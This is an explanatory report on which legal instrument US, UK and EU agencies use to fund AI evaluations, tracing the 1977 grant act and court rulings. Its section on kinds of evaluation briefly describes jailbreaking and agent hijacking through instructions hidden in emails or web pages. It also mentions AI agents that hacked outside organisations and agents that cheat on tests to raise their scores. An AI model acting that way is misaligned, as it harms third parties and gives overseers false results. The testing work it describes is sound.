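# Grant, cooperative agreement or procurement contract: choosing the legal instrument when a government pays for AI evaluations

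## What governments pay for when they fund AI evaluations, and the instruments they can use

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Governments carry out some evaluations with their own staff and pay outside evaluators, such as companies, universities or non-profits, to design or run others. Paying an evaluator requires a legal instrument, which is the type of agreement that sets out what each side owes the other. Public law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union distinguishes between buying a service for the government's own use and supporting work that serves the public. Different rules apply to each on competition, how closely officials may direct the work, and who may challenge the award. An agency that wants an evaluation therefore has to determine which of the two it is doing, which is not always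 obvious from the work itself.

### The government bodies

The main US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. By late October 2026 it had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows the federal government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) discusses in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Agreements the center signed before the change carry the name CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center receives $10 million a year, has the head of NIST standing in for a permanent director, and has stopped publishing its research.

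CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and runs a grants programme alongside its own research. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced another £120 million for AISI, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) links to testing new AI systems and developing technical standards.

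In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many different tasks) under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had powers, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models. But its evaluation unit had a staff of 36, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

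### Kinds of evaluation work

A testing body with 36 people, or with $10 million a year, cannot build every test it needs. This kind of shortage led CAISI to develop DualChem, a chemistry test, with the company Scale AI, which unveiled it in October 2026. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build good evaluations, while the government knew the risks and had the standing to bring people together (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

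An evaluation can measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it can be made to do. DualChem illustrates the first two. Its 600 questions are "dual-use", meaning that an honest chemist might ask them, but so might someone trying to make a harmful substance. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on them. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, which shows what they can do. In most cases they also answered questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use, which shows what they tend to do. To learn what a model can be made to do, testers have to attack it. They may "jailbreak" it by writing prompts that get round its safeguards. Or they may try agent hijacking, which means hiding hostile instructions in an email or a web page to see whether an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) obeys them.

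The work that governments pay for, or might pay for, falls into roughly six kinds.

- A test of a named model before release. The evaluator gets early access to one developer's model and reports while there is still time to change something. Access is often the hard part. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list memoranda of understanding under which frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, let CAISI test models before and after release and waive their terms of service so that testers can jailbreak them.
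- A private test set, meaning questions that the people running the test keep to themselves. Models learn from enormous amounts of public text, so a high score on a widely circulated test may only show that the model has met the questions before. Fenkell gave this as the reason for holding DualChem's data back. NIST's own AI Technology Evaluation, which Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, likewise grades models on exclusive data.
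- A public benchmark. A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed scoring rule, and a public one is open to anybody, so that developers, universities and other governments can run the same test and compare results. It loses value as models learn it. CAISI did something close to this when it released its improved code for testing agent hijacking as open source.
- A study with human participants. Some questions are about people as much as about models: whether a novice with a chatbot gets further with a laboratory procedure than a novice without one, for example. Evaluators call the difference "uplift". AISI's large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which appeared in the journal *Science*, belong here too.
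- Research on testing methods, with no particular model under examination. NIST has published work on statistical models for evaluations, and CAISI has studied how AI agents cheat on tests to raise their scores.
- A fund that pays other evaluators. Here the government's money goes to an intermediary, which picks evaluators and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, on the ground that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select.

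One project can include several of these kinds of work. DualChem is a private test set that Scale then used to test named models, and a team that builds a benchmark usually also does some research on methods. The kind of work is therefore a clue, sometimes a strong one, to the right legal instrument, but an agency still has to consider what it wants the work for.

### Three instruments, with one sum of money

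Suppose a US agency has $500,000 to spend and knows a non-profit evaluator with a good team for testing agent hijacking. The agency is considering letting a particular AI agent read its staff's email, and first wants to know how easily an outsider could take the agent over. It specifies the attacks it is worried about, the form of the report and the deadline. The evaluator runs the tests and delivers a confidential report, which the agency uses to make its decision. Because the agency is buying a service for its own use, the instrument is a procurement contract.

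Now suppose the agency pays the same $500,000 to the same team to build a public benchmark for agent hijacking. The evaluator proposed the project and wants to do it if someone covers the cost. The test cases and code go online, where developers and universities can use them. The agency may well run the benchmark too, but as one user among many. The agency has supported a public purpose, which is called assistance in the US.

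Assistance takes two forms, which differ in how much the agency expects to take part in the work. If it expects only to pay and read the progress reports, the award is a grant. If it expects its own scientists to take a substantial part, for example by helping to choose the attacks and running trial versions with the team, the award is a cooperative agreement. US lawyers call this expected participation "substantial involvement".

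The confidential report and the public benchmark differ in the principal purpose of the award, though the evaluator and the price are the same and the attacks could be too. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2023) bases the choice of instrument on that purpose. Publication alone does not determine the instrument. An agency that orders a benchmark because its own testing programme needs one, and later puts it online, has probably still bought something. UK and EU law word the test differently, defining a public contract by whether the supplier receives payment in return for what it supplies.

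The choice of instrument determines from the start which rules apply. In the United States, a procurement contract is subject to the federal procurement regulations, which set detailed procedures for competition and award, and to a large body of contract law. Assistance has separate rules, which have generally not included the procurement regulations. The evaluator in the example would owe the agency a report that meets its specification under a contract, but an honest account of how the money was used for the project under a grant.

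Another arrangement is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which the government may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but, in the statutory definition that CustomsMobile reproduces, "not funds to non-Federal parties". Examples include the CRADA behind DualChem and the one in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

### Why Congress passed the 1977 Act

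The three US definitions come from the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 (FGCAA). Until then, no general statute governed when agencies should use a grant and when they should use a contract. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported in *Agencies Need Better Guidance For Choosing Among Contracts, Grants, And Cooperative Agreements* (1981) that agencies had often treated the two as interchangeable, with little regard to their relationship with the recipient. Some had used grants to avoid competition and other procurement requirements.

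Officials also made the opposite mistake. When they felt they needed more control, they sometimes ran assistance awards as though they were contracts, imposing requirements designed for suppliers on recipients who were supposed to be pursuing their own public-spirited projects. The Commission on Government Procurement, which Congress had created in 1969 to study federal buying, reported both problems in 1972 and recommended a statute to separate procurement from assistance. The sums involved were growing quickly, with federal aid to state and local governments alone rising from $24 billion in 1970 to about $90 billion in fiscal year 1980.

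The *Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977* became law on 3 February 1978. In it, Congress found that uncertainty about the meaning of "contract", "grant" and "cooperative agreement" was causing confusion and waste for recipients as well as agencies, so it set common criteria for the whole executive branch. Congress also wanted to "maximize competition" for contracts, but only to "encourage" competition, where appropriate, for grants and cooperative agreements.

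Because of that difference in strength, an agency that already knows which evaluator it wants, and would rather not run a competition, still has a reason to call its purchase a grant. GAO found in 1981 that agencies were still using assistance where it thought a contract was right. One had done so to produce a guidance manual for a federal agency's own programme. An AI agency in a hurry to have a new model tested may be tempted to do the same, especially as the release date approaches.

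### The order of decisions

An agency choosing an instrument has five decisions to make, and a fixed order makes sense because an early decision can remove the need for a later one.

An agency choosing an instrument should first consider who will use the result. If the agency mainly wants the work for itself, as with the confidential report on the email agent, US law points to a procurement contract, and the agency doesn't have to choose between a grant and a cooperative agreement.

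If the work mainly serves the public, the agency must then check that it has the power to give money away for that purpose. The FGCAA doesn't grant that power; it only sorts awards into types. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on *The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977*, EPA's authority to fund assistance comes from statutes such as the Clean Air Act. GAO rejected some officials' reading of the 1977 Act as a broad new licence to make awards. Without a statute that lets it support research on AI testing, an agency cannot make the $500,000 grant, however useful the benchmark would be to others.

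The agency next considers how much direction the work needs. If it has the power to give assistance, the answer decides between a grant and a cooperative agreement. The answer can also reopen the question of whether the agency is making a purchase. One of EPA's questions for identifying a purchase is whether the agency is providing the specifications, so officials drafting a detailed list of required tests should ask again whose project it is.

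The fourth consideration is how soon the agency needs the result. Speed is a good reason to start early or to choose one lawful route over another, but not to describe a purchase as support.

Last, the agency should consider who could object. In the running example, a commercial security firm might have wanted to bid on testing the email agent. If the agency gives that job to the non-profit as a "grant", the firm loses the chance to compete for $500,000 of work and has good reason to complain.

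## Applying the US test step by step

Whether that security firm has a good complaint depends on the FGCAA, sections 6301 to 6308 of the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). An official first uses section 6303 to decide whether the award is a purchase or assistance. If it is assistance, the official uses sections 6304 and 6305 to choose between a grant and a cooperative agreement. Some payments are neither grants nor cooperative agreements under the Act, including loans, insurance and cash that the government gives directly to an individual.

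### Step one: is the government buying something?

Section 6303(1) requires an agency to use a procurement contract when the principal purpose is to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit ...". If an award has several purposes, only the principal one counts.

The words "direct benefit or use" have caused the most trouble. In 1981 GAO found officials who thought they needed a contract only if the government benefited more than anyone else. One official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development defended a cooperative agreement with a university to evaluate a federal programme by arguing that the researchers, the programme's recipients and the general public together gained more than the government did. GAO called this reading questionable because it added a test that Congress had not put in the Act. The same reading would also let an agency treat almost any AI safety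 test as assistance, since the public gains far more than the agency if a test stops a dangerous release.

An agency can be buying something even if it doesn't take delivery of the product itself. The Community Services Administration, a federal anti-poverty agency, considered paying a firm to write guidance manuals for local community action agencies. Its officials argued that this was not a purchase because the manuals would go to the local agencies, but GAO disagreed. If Congress has authorised an agency to help one group, and the agency pays somebody else to deliver that help, the agency is buying a service. By the same reasoning, an AI agency that hires a company to test models and send the results straight to their developers is probably buying the tests.

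GAO advised officials to start with the law behind the programme and check whether Congress told the agency to do the work itself or to help others do it. EPA had switched from contracts to cooperative agreements for its research on the health effects of pesticides, and GAO saw some support for that in the agency's legislation. But EPA's programme officials and one recipient both described the research as mainly for EPA's own use in monitoring and regulating pesticides, which suggested a contract. Many AI evaluations are similar, because a government body wants information before it makes its own decision.

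### An option that runs one way

Under section 6303(2), an agency may also use a procurement contract when it "decides in a specific instance" that one is appropriate. An official can therefore use a contract even for a project that mainly serves the public. Sections 6304 and 6305 contain no matching option, so an agency that is buying something cannot use a grant just because it would be more convenient.

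When the purpose is in doubt, a contract is the safer choice under the FGCAA. Suppose the agency in the running example cannot tell whether the agent-hijacking benchmark is mainly for its own testers or for the field. A contract is lawful either way, but a grant is lawful only if the benchmark is mainly for the field.

That doesn't make it sensible to use contracts for everything, since needless supplier paperwork was one of the problems that led to the Act. The phrase "in a specific instance" also reads more naturally as allowing a reasoned exception than a standing policy.

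### Finding the power to make an award

If the agency is not buying, the official turns to section 6304(1), which requires a grant to serve "a public purpose of support or stimulation authorized by a law". Section 6305(1) sets the same requirement for cooperative agreements. Stimulation here means getting others to do more of something, such as building tests for AI agents. "A law" means a statute other than the FGCAA.

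According to *Financial Assistance or Procurement* (Sharp, 1998), a memorandum from Commerce Department lawyers, Congress must clearly have authorised assistance, either in the agency's own legislation or in an appropriation act, because assistance gives public money to an outsider. A procurement contract needs no such specific permission, because an agency may buy what it needs to carry out the mission Congress gave it.

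The Rural Electrification Administration seems to have got this wrong in 1979, when it awarded a grant to a cable manufacturer to develop a splice closure for buried telephone cable. For telephone service, the agency could only make loans, and only to organisations that provided the service or planned to. GAO concluded that the grant did not appear to fall within the agency's authority, even if the closure might have been useful to rural telephone companies.

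NIST, which houses CAISI, is in a much better position. Section 272(b)(4) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), lets it enter into contracts, including "grants and cooperative agreements or other transactions, as may be necessary" for its work. Congress added grants and cooperative agreements in 2007 and "other transactions" in 2022. NIST may use any of these instruments only "in furtherance of the purposes of this chapter", so an official still has to find a purpose that covers the project.

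The most relevant provision for AI testing is section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code, which deals with AI standards. NIST's director may "support measurement research and development of best practices and voluntary standards" for trustworthy AI. Congress said this may include "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks for accuracy, transparency, verifiability, and safety assurance" and the ability of AI systems to "withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks". A public benchmark for agent hijacking fits both descriptions. Subsection (b)(5) repeats the list of instruments for AI work, and subsection (g) lets the director set up testbeds, including ones that examine attacks on AI systems. In 2022 Congress also told NIST to continue supporting AI development, and the U.S. Code now lists technical standards and guidelines for "safe and trustworthy" AI among the subjects of that support.

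In light of GAO's advice, the verbs in these powers matter. Under section 278h-1(b)(1), NIST may "support" research, which suggests assistance. But under section 272(c)(14) of the U.S. Code it may "perform research to develop standards and test methods" for computer systems, and under section 278h-1(b)(2) it may "produce" data sets for AI research. Those are jobs for NIST itself, so paying an evaluator to do one of them on its behalf looks more like a purchase. The verbs won't settle every case, because NIST's general powers are broad and a project may fall under several of them.

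An agency with the power to make awards also needs the money to fund them. In section 278h-1(h), Congress authorised appropriations for NIST's AI work that rose from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025, and it listed no later years. These authorisations don't release funds, so CAISI's $10 million a year is a better guide to what it can afford.

NIST can also use "other transactions", which are agreements that are not contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. They may suit an unusual arrangement with an AI developer, but a note to section 272 in the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress every year on when NIST used them and why it needed to. The Commerce Department also has "joint project authority", which lets it work with an outside body on a project of mutual interest and pay its own share of the costs. Sharp warned that officials sometimes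 confuse this with assistance. It differs because the department does not give its partner money to carry out the work.

### Step two: will officials take part in the work?

If the award is assistance and the agency has the power to make it, the choice between a grant and a cooperative agreement depends on whether the agency expects substantial involvement "when carrying out the activity". The official has to predict this before signing. The activity is the project itself, so help with planning may not count. In one recycling programme, EPA headquarters prescribed cooperative agreements because the work needed close cooperation, but regional officials told GAO that they were closely involved only in planning and that grants might be more appropriate.

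Congress left the definition of substantial involvement to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which may issue guidelines under what is now section 6307(1). OMB published its guidelines on 18 August 1978, at 43 Fed. Reg. 36860, and treated involvement as a matter of degree. By GAO's account, an agency is not substantially involved if the recipient can expect to run the project without the agency's collaboration or intervention, as long as the recipient follows the terms of the award. The agency is substantially involved if the recipient can expect officials to help manage the project.

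OMB added eight examples, meant as a frame of reference and not as a checklist. In one, the agency reviews and approves each stage of the work before the next can begin. In another, it is more involved than usual in the recipient's choice of subcontractors. OMB excluded site visits, progress reports, financial reports and audits, which it called normal stewardship.

Individual agencies have since put this in more concrete terms. For research, the test in OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a Department of Energy guide, is whether a federal employee is "actively assisting, guiding, coordinating, or participating in the project". Usually that employee either divides resources among sub-projects or sites, or does some of the research. The Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) mentions expertise, specialised equipment or labour that the recipient could not otherwise get. It also wants each cooperative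 agreement to detail who is responsible for what, partly to protect the government from liability.

If the team building the public benchmark must wait for the agency to approve its first test cases before building the rest, the project matches OMB's illustration about stages. That is a reason to consider a cooperative agreement, though OMB did not say that any single illustration was enough.

GAO thought these guidelines left too much to individual judgment. Officials tended to regard whatever they usually did as normal stewardship, and so conclude that they were not substantially involved. GAO suggested comparing recipients within a programme. If an agency controls one recipient more tightly than the others, or works with it more closely, a cooperative agreement may be right for that recipient. GAO admitted that under this approach two agencies might give similar awards different names.

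GAO and OMB also disagreed about whether detailed instructions that an agency sets before the award could amount to substantial involvement on their own. GAO believed they could, because they restrict the recipient throughout the project. OMB looked for close monitoring or operational involvement as well. Detailed instructions may also be a sign that the agency is buying.

That is why the two steps have to stay in order. In 1980 the National Institute of Corrections planned a cooperative agreement under which an accounting firm would pay the institute's consultants on the institute's instructions. Staff defended the choice partly because they expected to be substantially involved with the firm. A Justice Department auditor believed that the institute was clearly buying accounting services but, because of that expected involvement, hesitated to say that it had to use a contract. GAO answered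 that involvement has no bearing on whether an agency is buying. An agency buying an AI evaluation therefore can't turn the purchase into a cooperative agreement by assigning two of its scientists to the project.

### Research is not automatically assistance

In its 1978 guidance, OMB wrote that the choice of instrument depends on "the character of the specific transaction", not on "a functional activity or class of recipient". It was responding to a suggestion that the FGCAA simply replaced an older law that had let agencies use grants for research. Many AI evaluators are universities or non-profits, and much of their work is research. Sharp, who wrote after a lawsuit over one of the Commerce Department's cooperative agreements, quoted the guidance and said that many programme officials wrongly assume such work calls for a grant or a cooperative agreement. The evaluator in the running example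 is a non-profit, but the confidential report on the email agent is still a purchase.

Sharp also listed examples of purchases and assistance. The purchases included copying an agency's records from decaying microfilm, moving its data out of an old mainframe, and monitoring the air quality in its buildings. The air monitoring is the closest to an AI evaluation, since the agency wants a measurement of something its own staff will be exposed to, as they would be to the email agent. The assistance examples included fisheries research by a group of universities that Congress had authorised an agency to help, and a project to bring together users of environmental data to advise an agency on how to archive and share it. The second is less obvious because the agency gets advice about its own archive, but Sharp counted it as assistance because the principal purpose was to make the data more useful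 to its outside users.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has its own version of the test for research and development, long found at FAR 35.003(a). Agencies may use contracts only when the principal purpose is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. They should use grants or cooperative agreements when the principal purpose is to "stimulate or support research and development for another public purpose".

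The rewrite of the whole FAR kept that rule but changed its number. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, announced new text for Part 35 on 24 July 2025 in *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). In the new text, published in *FAR Overhaul*, the rule is at 35.002(a) and uses "must" instead of "shall" in limiting contracts to purchases. Virtually all agencies have adopted the council's new texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The council proposed Part 35 as a formal rule on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final version, so officials will see both the old and new numbers for now.

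The word "only" in this rule is hard to reconcile with section 6303(2) of the FGCAA, which lets an agency choose a contract even for work that mainly serves the public. A statute outranks a regulation, so agencies can presumably still choose a contract for research of this kind. But a contracting officer who does so for a study of testing methods should expect to explain why.

Some AI evaluations are not research and development. The definition of "development" in *FAR Overhaul* includes the testing or evaluation of "a potential new product or service", which could cover testing a model before release. Running a standard test on a model that is already on sale seems closer to an ordinary service. If it is an ordinary service, Part 35 does not apply, but section 6303 still does.

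OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), proposed in May, would revise the government-wide requirements for managing grants and cooperative agreements. It cannot change the principal purpose test, which only Congress can amend.

### Projects that are part purchase and part support

Some projects need both a grant and a contract. Suppose the agency wants the public benchmark and also wants the same team to test the agency's own email agent. Under section 6308, an agency does not have to use a single legal relationship for a jointly financed project that draws on "more than one program or appropriation" when different parts of the project call for different ones. The agency could support the benchmark with a grant from its research budget and buy the confidential test with a contract from its computing budget.

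Sharp described section 6308 as letting an agency use several instruments whenever different parts of a project call for them, but the section's wording is narrower. So if all the money comes from one programme, the cautious course is to write two separate awards and apply the test to each.

An evaluator may need expensive servers and want to keep them afterwards, but this need not affect the choice of instrument. Under section 6306, an agency can let a non-profit university or research organisation own equipment bought with scientific research funding under any of the three instruments.

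### A working checklist

EPA gives its staff six questions for telling a purchase from assistance. The first three in the table below concern benefit or use, and the rest concern support or stimulation. The answers are for the two $500,000 projects in the running example.

| Question | Confidential test of the email agent | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agency the direct beneficiary or user? | Yes, it will decide whether to let the agent read staff email | Only as one user among many |
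| Does the agency provide the specifications? | Yes, including the attacks and the form of the report | No, the evaluator designed the project |
| Is the project based on needs the agency identified? | Yes | Mostly not, though the agency agrees that the field needs a better test |
| Is the applicant doing the project for its own purpose? | No, it would not run this test unless hired | Yes |
| Is the agency merely supporting the project? | No | Yes |
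| Is the benefit to the agency incidental? | No | Yes, even if the agency later runs the benchmark |

The answers for a real project will often be mixed, and counting them is no substitute for deciding the principal purpose. The first question needs the most care because it can lead back to the mistake of asking who benefits most. GAO has accepted that an agency has discretion when it has the power both to buy and to assist and the principal purpose is hard to determine.

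That discretion does not extend to considerations outside the Act. From a 1980 telephone survey, GAO estimated that 77% of officials mixed the Act's criteria with others when choosing between procurement and assistance, and that another 8% did not use the Act's criteria at all. The other considerations, such as what recipients preferred, tended to push officials towards assistance. As a partial safeguard, the 1978 guidance requires someone at policy level to make or review the general decision on whether a programme is principally procurement or assistance, and requires the agency to document how it reached that decision.

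If a project does not fit the Act, the agency can ask OMB for an exemption under section 6307(2), which covers single transactions as well as whole programmes. An earlier version of that power expired in March 1981. GAO thought OMB had used it judiciously and recommended renewing it, which Congress did in April 1982.

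## How courts and auditors have drawn the US line

An agency that chooses a cooperative agreement runs the risk that someone will convince GAO or a judge that it was really buying something. The two most important rulings on this risk come from the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, the trial court for federal contract disputes. In 2014 the appeals court found that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had used the label "cooperative agreement" for a purchase. Two years later it accepted cooperative agreements with farmers, although one of the three judges thought those were purchases too.

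### HUD and its contract administrators

HUD pays part of the rent for low-income families in privately owned buildings. It had signed about 21,000 of the subsidy contracts directly with landlords and had to administer them. In the late 1990s, facing budget cuts and planning to shrink its staff by a third, it decided to hand this work to state and local public housing agencies. It ran a competition in 1999 to choose one agency per state (two in California) and offered the winners fees for administering the contracts.

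HUD ran the competition again in 2011 and estimated the savings at more than $100 million a year. The losers filed 66 bid protests (formal challenges to an award) with GAO. HUD withdrew the disputed awards and held a new competition in March 2012. This time it expressly called the awards cooperative agreements and said it would reject any out-of-state agency if a qualified in-state one applied. Several agencies that had won work outside their home states protested. HUD admitted it had not followed procurement law, so the outcome depended on whether the awards were procurement contracts.

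GAO decided in August 2012 that HUD's agreements with the housing agencies were procurement contracts. Most of the money only passed through the agencies, which had no rights over it and had to return any surplus to HUD. The agencies did keep a fee, but GAO saw it as payment for work that HUD owed landlords under its own contracts. GAO can only make recommendations, and HUD went ahead anyway. Agencies seldom reject GAO's recommendations. The protesters counted ten refusals between 1997 and 2012, a period in which GAO upheld 1,099 protests.

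HUD initially won in the Court of Federal Claims, in *CMS Contract Management Services v. United States* (2013). HUD had conceded that if Congress required it to contract with the landlords itself, paying somebody else to administer those contracts would be a purchase. Judge Thomas Wheeler found no such requirement in the housing statutes. Congress had told HUD to renew the subsidies but had left it free to work through housing agencies.

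Wheeler also pointed out that the Housing Act's purpose since 1937 had been to help states and local governments provide housing, and that HUD gave these awards only to public housing agencies. He reasoned that HUD would have had no reason to exclude private firms if it merely wanted routine work done, so it must have regarded the agencies as partners. He saw no reason why HUD couldn't both share responsibility with the states and save money.

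The Federal Circuit reversed Wheeler in March 2014, concluding that HUD's main purpose was to get help with its own oversight work. The court's opinion, an appendix to the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, relies heavily on HUD's own statements. In a budget request for another $209 million, HUD had told Congress that it planned to "procure the services of contract administrators", partly "to release HUD staff for those duties that only government can perform". It had also told applicants in 1999 that it would look for the best overall value to the department, and had regularly described the housing agencies as support for its field staff.

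The court also held that HUD had not transferred "a thing of value" to the housing agencies, as the FGCAA requires for assistance. The subsidies were for the landlords, and the fees appeared only to cover the cost of administering contracts on HUD's behalf. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because many research grants only cover the recipient's costs. The reasoning makes more sense if it depends on the agencies doing the work on HUD's behalf. GAO had been more careful, accepting that the fee was a thing of value but finding that HUD was not paying it to support the housing agencies' own mission.

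An agency that pays for model testing should therefore be careful what it writes long before it makes an award. If the agency in the running example tells Congress in its budget request that it is short of testers and will use outside evaluators to free its own scientists for classified work, and then funds those evaluators through cooperative agreements, a rival evaluator can quote the request against it. Pointing out that the evaluators are universities or non-profits with a public mission won't help the agency much, since the housing agencies were also public bodies with their own mission.

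### The government's case against the ruling

In January 2015 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the Federal Circuit had misread the FGCAA. Its simplest argument was that money is always a thing of value. The original Act had listed "money, property, services, or anything of value". Congress shortened the phrase when it reorganised that part of the U.S. Code in 1982, but declared that it was not changing the substance. The department compared the subsidies to a $1 million donation that a charity must spend on scholarships. The charity has still received something, even though the money ends up with students. I think the department had much the better argument on this point.

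The department also objected to treating relief for HUD's staff as a sign of a purchase. Federal employees could do almost any job that a state or local body does with federal money, so by that reasoning nearly everything would be a purchase. Likewise, CAISI's scientists could in principle build any AI benchmark that a university builds with a grant. But the Federal Circuit also had evidence that HUD had been doing this particular job, had decided it could no longer spare the people, and had looked for somebody to take it over.

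HUD argued that the ruling would force it to negotiate changes with each housing agency separately, whereas its existing agreements let it impose new requirements on all of them at once. It might have to let private firms compete, although the Housing Act directed it to work with public housing agencies. The ruling directly affected a programme worth about $9 billion a year, and HUD feared it would also affect a related one worth $15 billion. The department added that agencies might become reluctant to use grants and cooperative agreements, through which the government pays out more than $580 billion a year.

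The housing agencies replied that the ruling was narrow and tied to its facts. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2015, which left the ruling binding on the Court of Federal Claims but did not endorse it.

### When the paid body serves somebody else

HUD's defence was complicated by what lawyers call the intermediary problem, which GAO had already dealt with in the case of the manuals for community action agencies. The programme as a whole plainly helps the public, but the question is whether to consider the whole programme or only the agency's relationship with the body it pays.

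In a 1981 report on the bill that amended the FGCAA the following year, a Senate committee wrote that the choice "depends solely on the principal federal purpose in the relationship with the intermediary", and that whether the intermediary's work also benefits someone else is "irrelevant". For the same service, the government therefore needs a procurement contract if it mainly wants to acquire the service and pass it on, but can use assistance if it mainly wants to help the intermediary provide it.

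The purpose of the programme still matters as evidence. Under GAO's manual on appropriations law, which the Justice Department cited in its petition, an agency may use a cooperative agreement with an intermediary that will spend its time serving third parties if Congress made bodies like it eligible for help. Otherwise the intermediary is a supplier, as GAO had advised in 1981.

In the HUD case, the Federal Circuit quoted only part of the Senate report and wrote that in an intermediary relationship "the proper instrument is a procurement contract", as if this were always true. By March 2015, when the Department of Justice filed its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, even the housing agencies accepted that some intermediaries can properly receive cooperative agreements. They maintained that the court had never meant otherwise. The department answered that the Court of Federal Claims had already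 read the Federal Circuit's sentence as a general rule in another case.

An earlier dispute shows how an agency can procure an intermediary's services without paying for them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, lets outside companies teach its introductory safety courses online. In 2011 it invited companies to apply for five-year "nonfinancial cooperative agreements". OSHA would pay the companies nothing, but they could charge students. It would approve the courses, cap the fees and appraise each company every year. In January 2012 it chose ten companies and turned down 360Training, which had been teaching the courses, because of the company's past performance.

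When 360Training sued, Judge Damich (2012), in *360Training.com, Inc. v. United States*, looked first at what Congress had told OSHA to do. The law required OSHA to "provide for the establishment and supervision" of safety training, not to support other people's training or encourage more of it. OSHA had designed a programme to meet its own duty and then found others to carry it out, so it was obtaining their services. In exchange, the companies got permission to earn fees. In a later opinion in the same case, the Court of Federal Claims stressed how tightly OSHA wanted to control the courses and the companies' business practices. Occupational Health & Safety's *Status Quo Resumed for Online Training Providers* (2012) reported that OSHA cancelled all ten selections.

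Damich contrasted OSHA's position with a case about Army research grants to small businesses. Congress had set up that programme to stimulate technological development and assist small firms, and the court had held that the grants were not part of a procurement. NIST's power to "support" measurement research is similar, which should help an agency fund an evaluator's work on testing methods.

Part of Damich's reasoning no longer holds. He decided that his court could hear the case under a broad definition of "procurement" in a different statute, so he never ruled on whether OSHA had broken the FGCAA. He acknowledged that a proper cooperative agreement might also be a procurement, a result he called "somewhat anomalous". The Federal Circuit has since told judges to read the two statutes together. But his account of how a statutory duty can turn an agency into a buyer is still useful, and it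 closely resembles GAO's 1981 advice.

A scheme like OSHA's could easily appear in AI testing. Congress might order an agency to test every frontier model before release, and the agency might let five evaluators do the testing and charge the developers, while prescribing the tests and capping the fees. Even if no federal money changed hands, on Damich's reasoning the agency would still be obtaining the evaluators' services, because they would be doing its job. If Congress had instead told the agency to help independent evaluators grow, and the agency gave them computing power for tests of their own design, the agency would have a good case for treating the arrangement as assistance.

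The same distinction applies to a fund that pays other evaluators. If the agency picks the evaluators, sets their funding, and hires a foundation to send out the payments and collect the receipts, the foundation is in much the same position as HUD's housing agencies. Suppose instead that the foundation already runs a programme to strengthen independent testing and chooses the projects itself. A grant to the foundation is then easier to defend if Congress has authorised support for such bodies, even though most of the money will go on to others.

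### Farmers in wildlife refuges

The Federal Circuit returned to the question in a case about farming on wildlife refuges. The Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) lets private farmers grow crops there. Under the usual agreement, no money changes hands. The farmer keeps 75% of the crop and leaves the rest for migratory birds and other wildlife, while FWS advises on what to plant, which methods and chemicals to use, and when to harvest. Jay Hymas, who lived near a refuge in Washington State, applied for land in 2013 and 2014. FWS gave priority to farmers who had worked the refuges before and turned him down.

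Hymas sued, arguing that FWS was buying farming services and should have held an open competition. The Court of Federal Claims agreed in 2014, relying partly on the HUD ruling and treating the farmers as intermediaries who helped FWS feed the birds. The Federal Circuit threw out that judgment by two votes to one.

In *Hymas v. United States* (2016), Judge Wallach, writing for the majority, first considered whether Congress had allowed the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) to make cooperative agreements with individual farmers. A 1958 law mentioned agreements with "public or private agencies and organizations", and since 1960 FWS had read similar wording to cover any person. Wallach found the phrase ambiguous and accepted the agency's reading under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. He also found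 that a later law explicitly gave FWS the same power.

The majority then applied the FGCAA and concluded that FWS mainly wanted to give the farmers something of value, the right to farm refuge land and keep most of the crop, in order to conserve wildlife. FWS benefited only indirectly, because the farmers and the wildlife used up the whole crop and left the agency nothing to use or sell. Since these were proper cooperative agreements, the Court of Federal Claims had no power to hear a bid protest about them.

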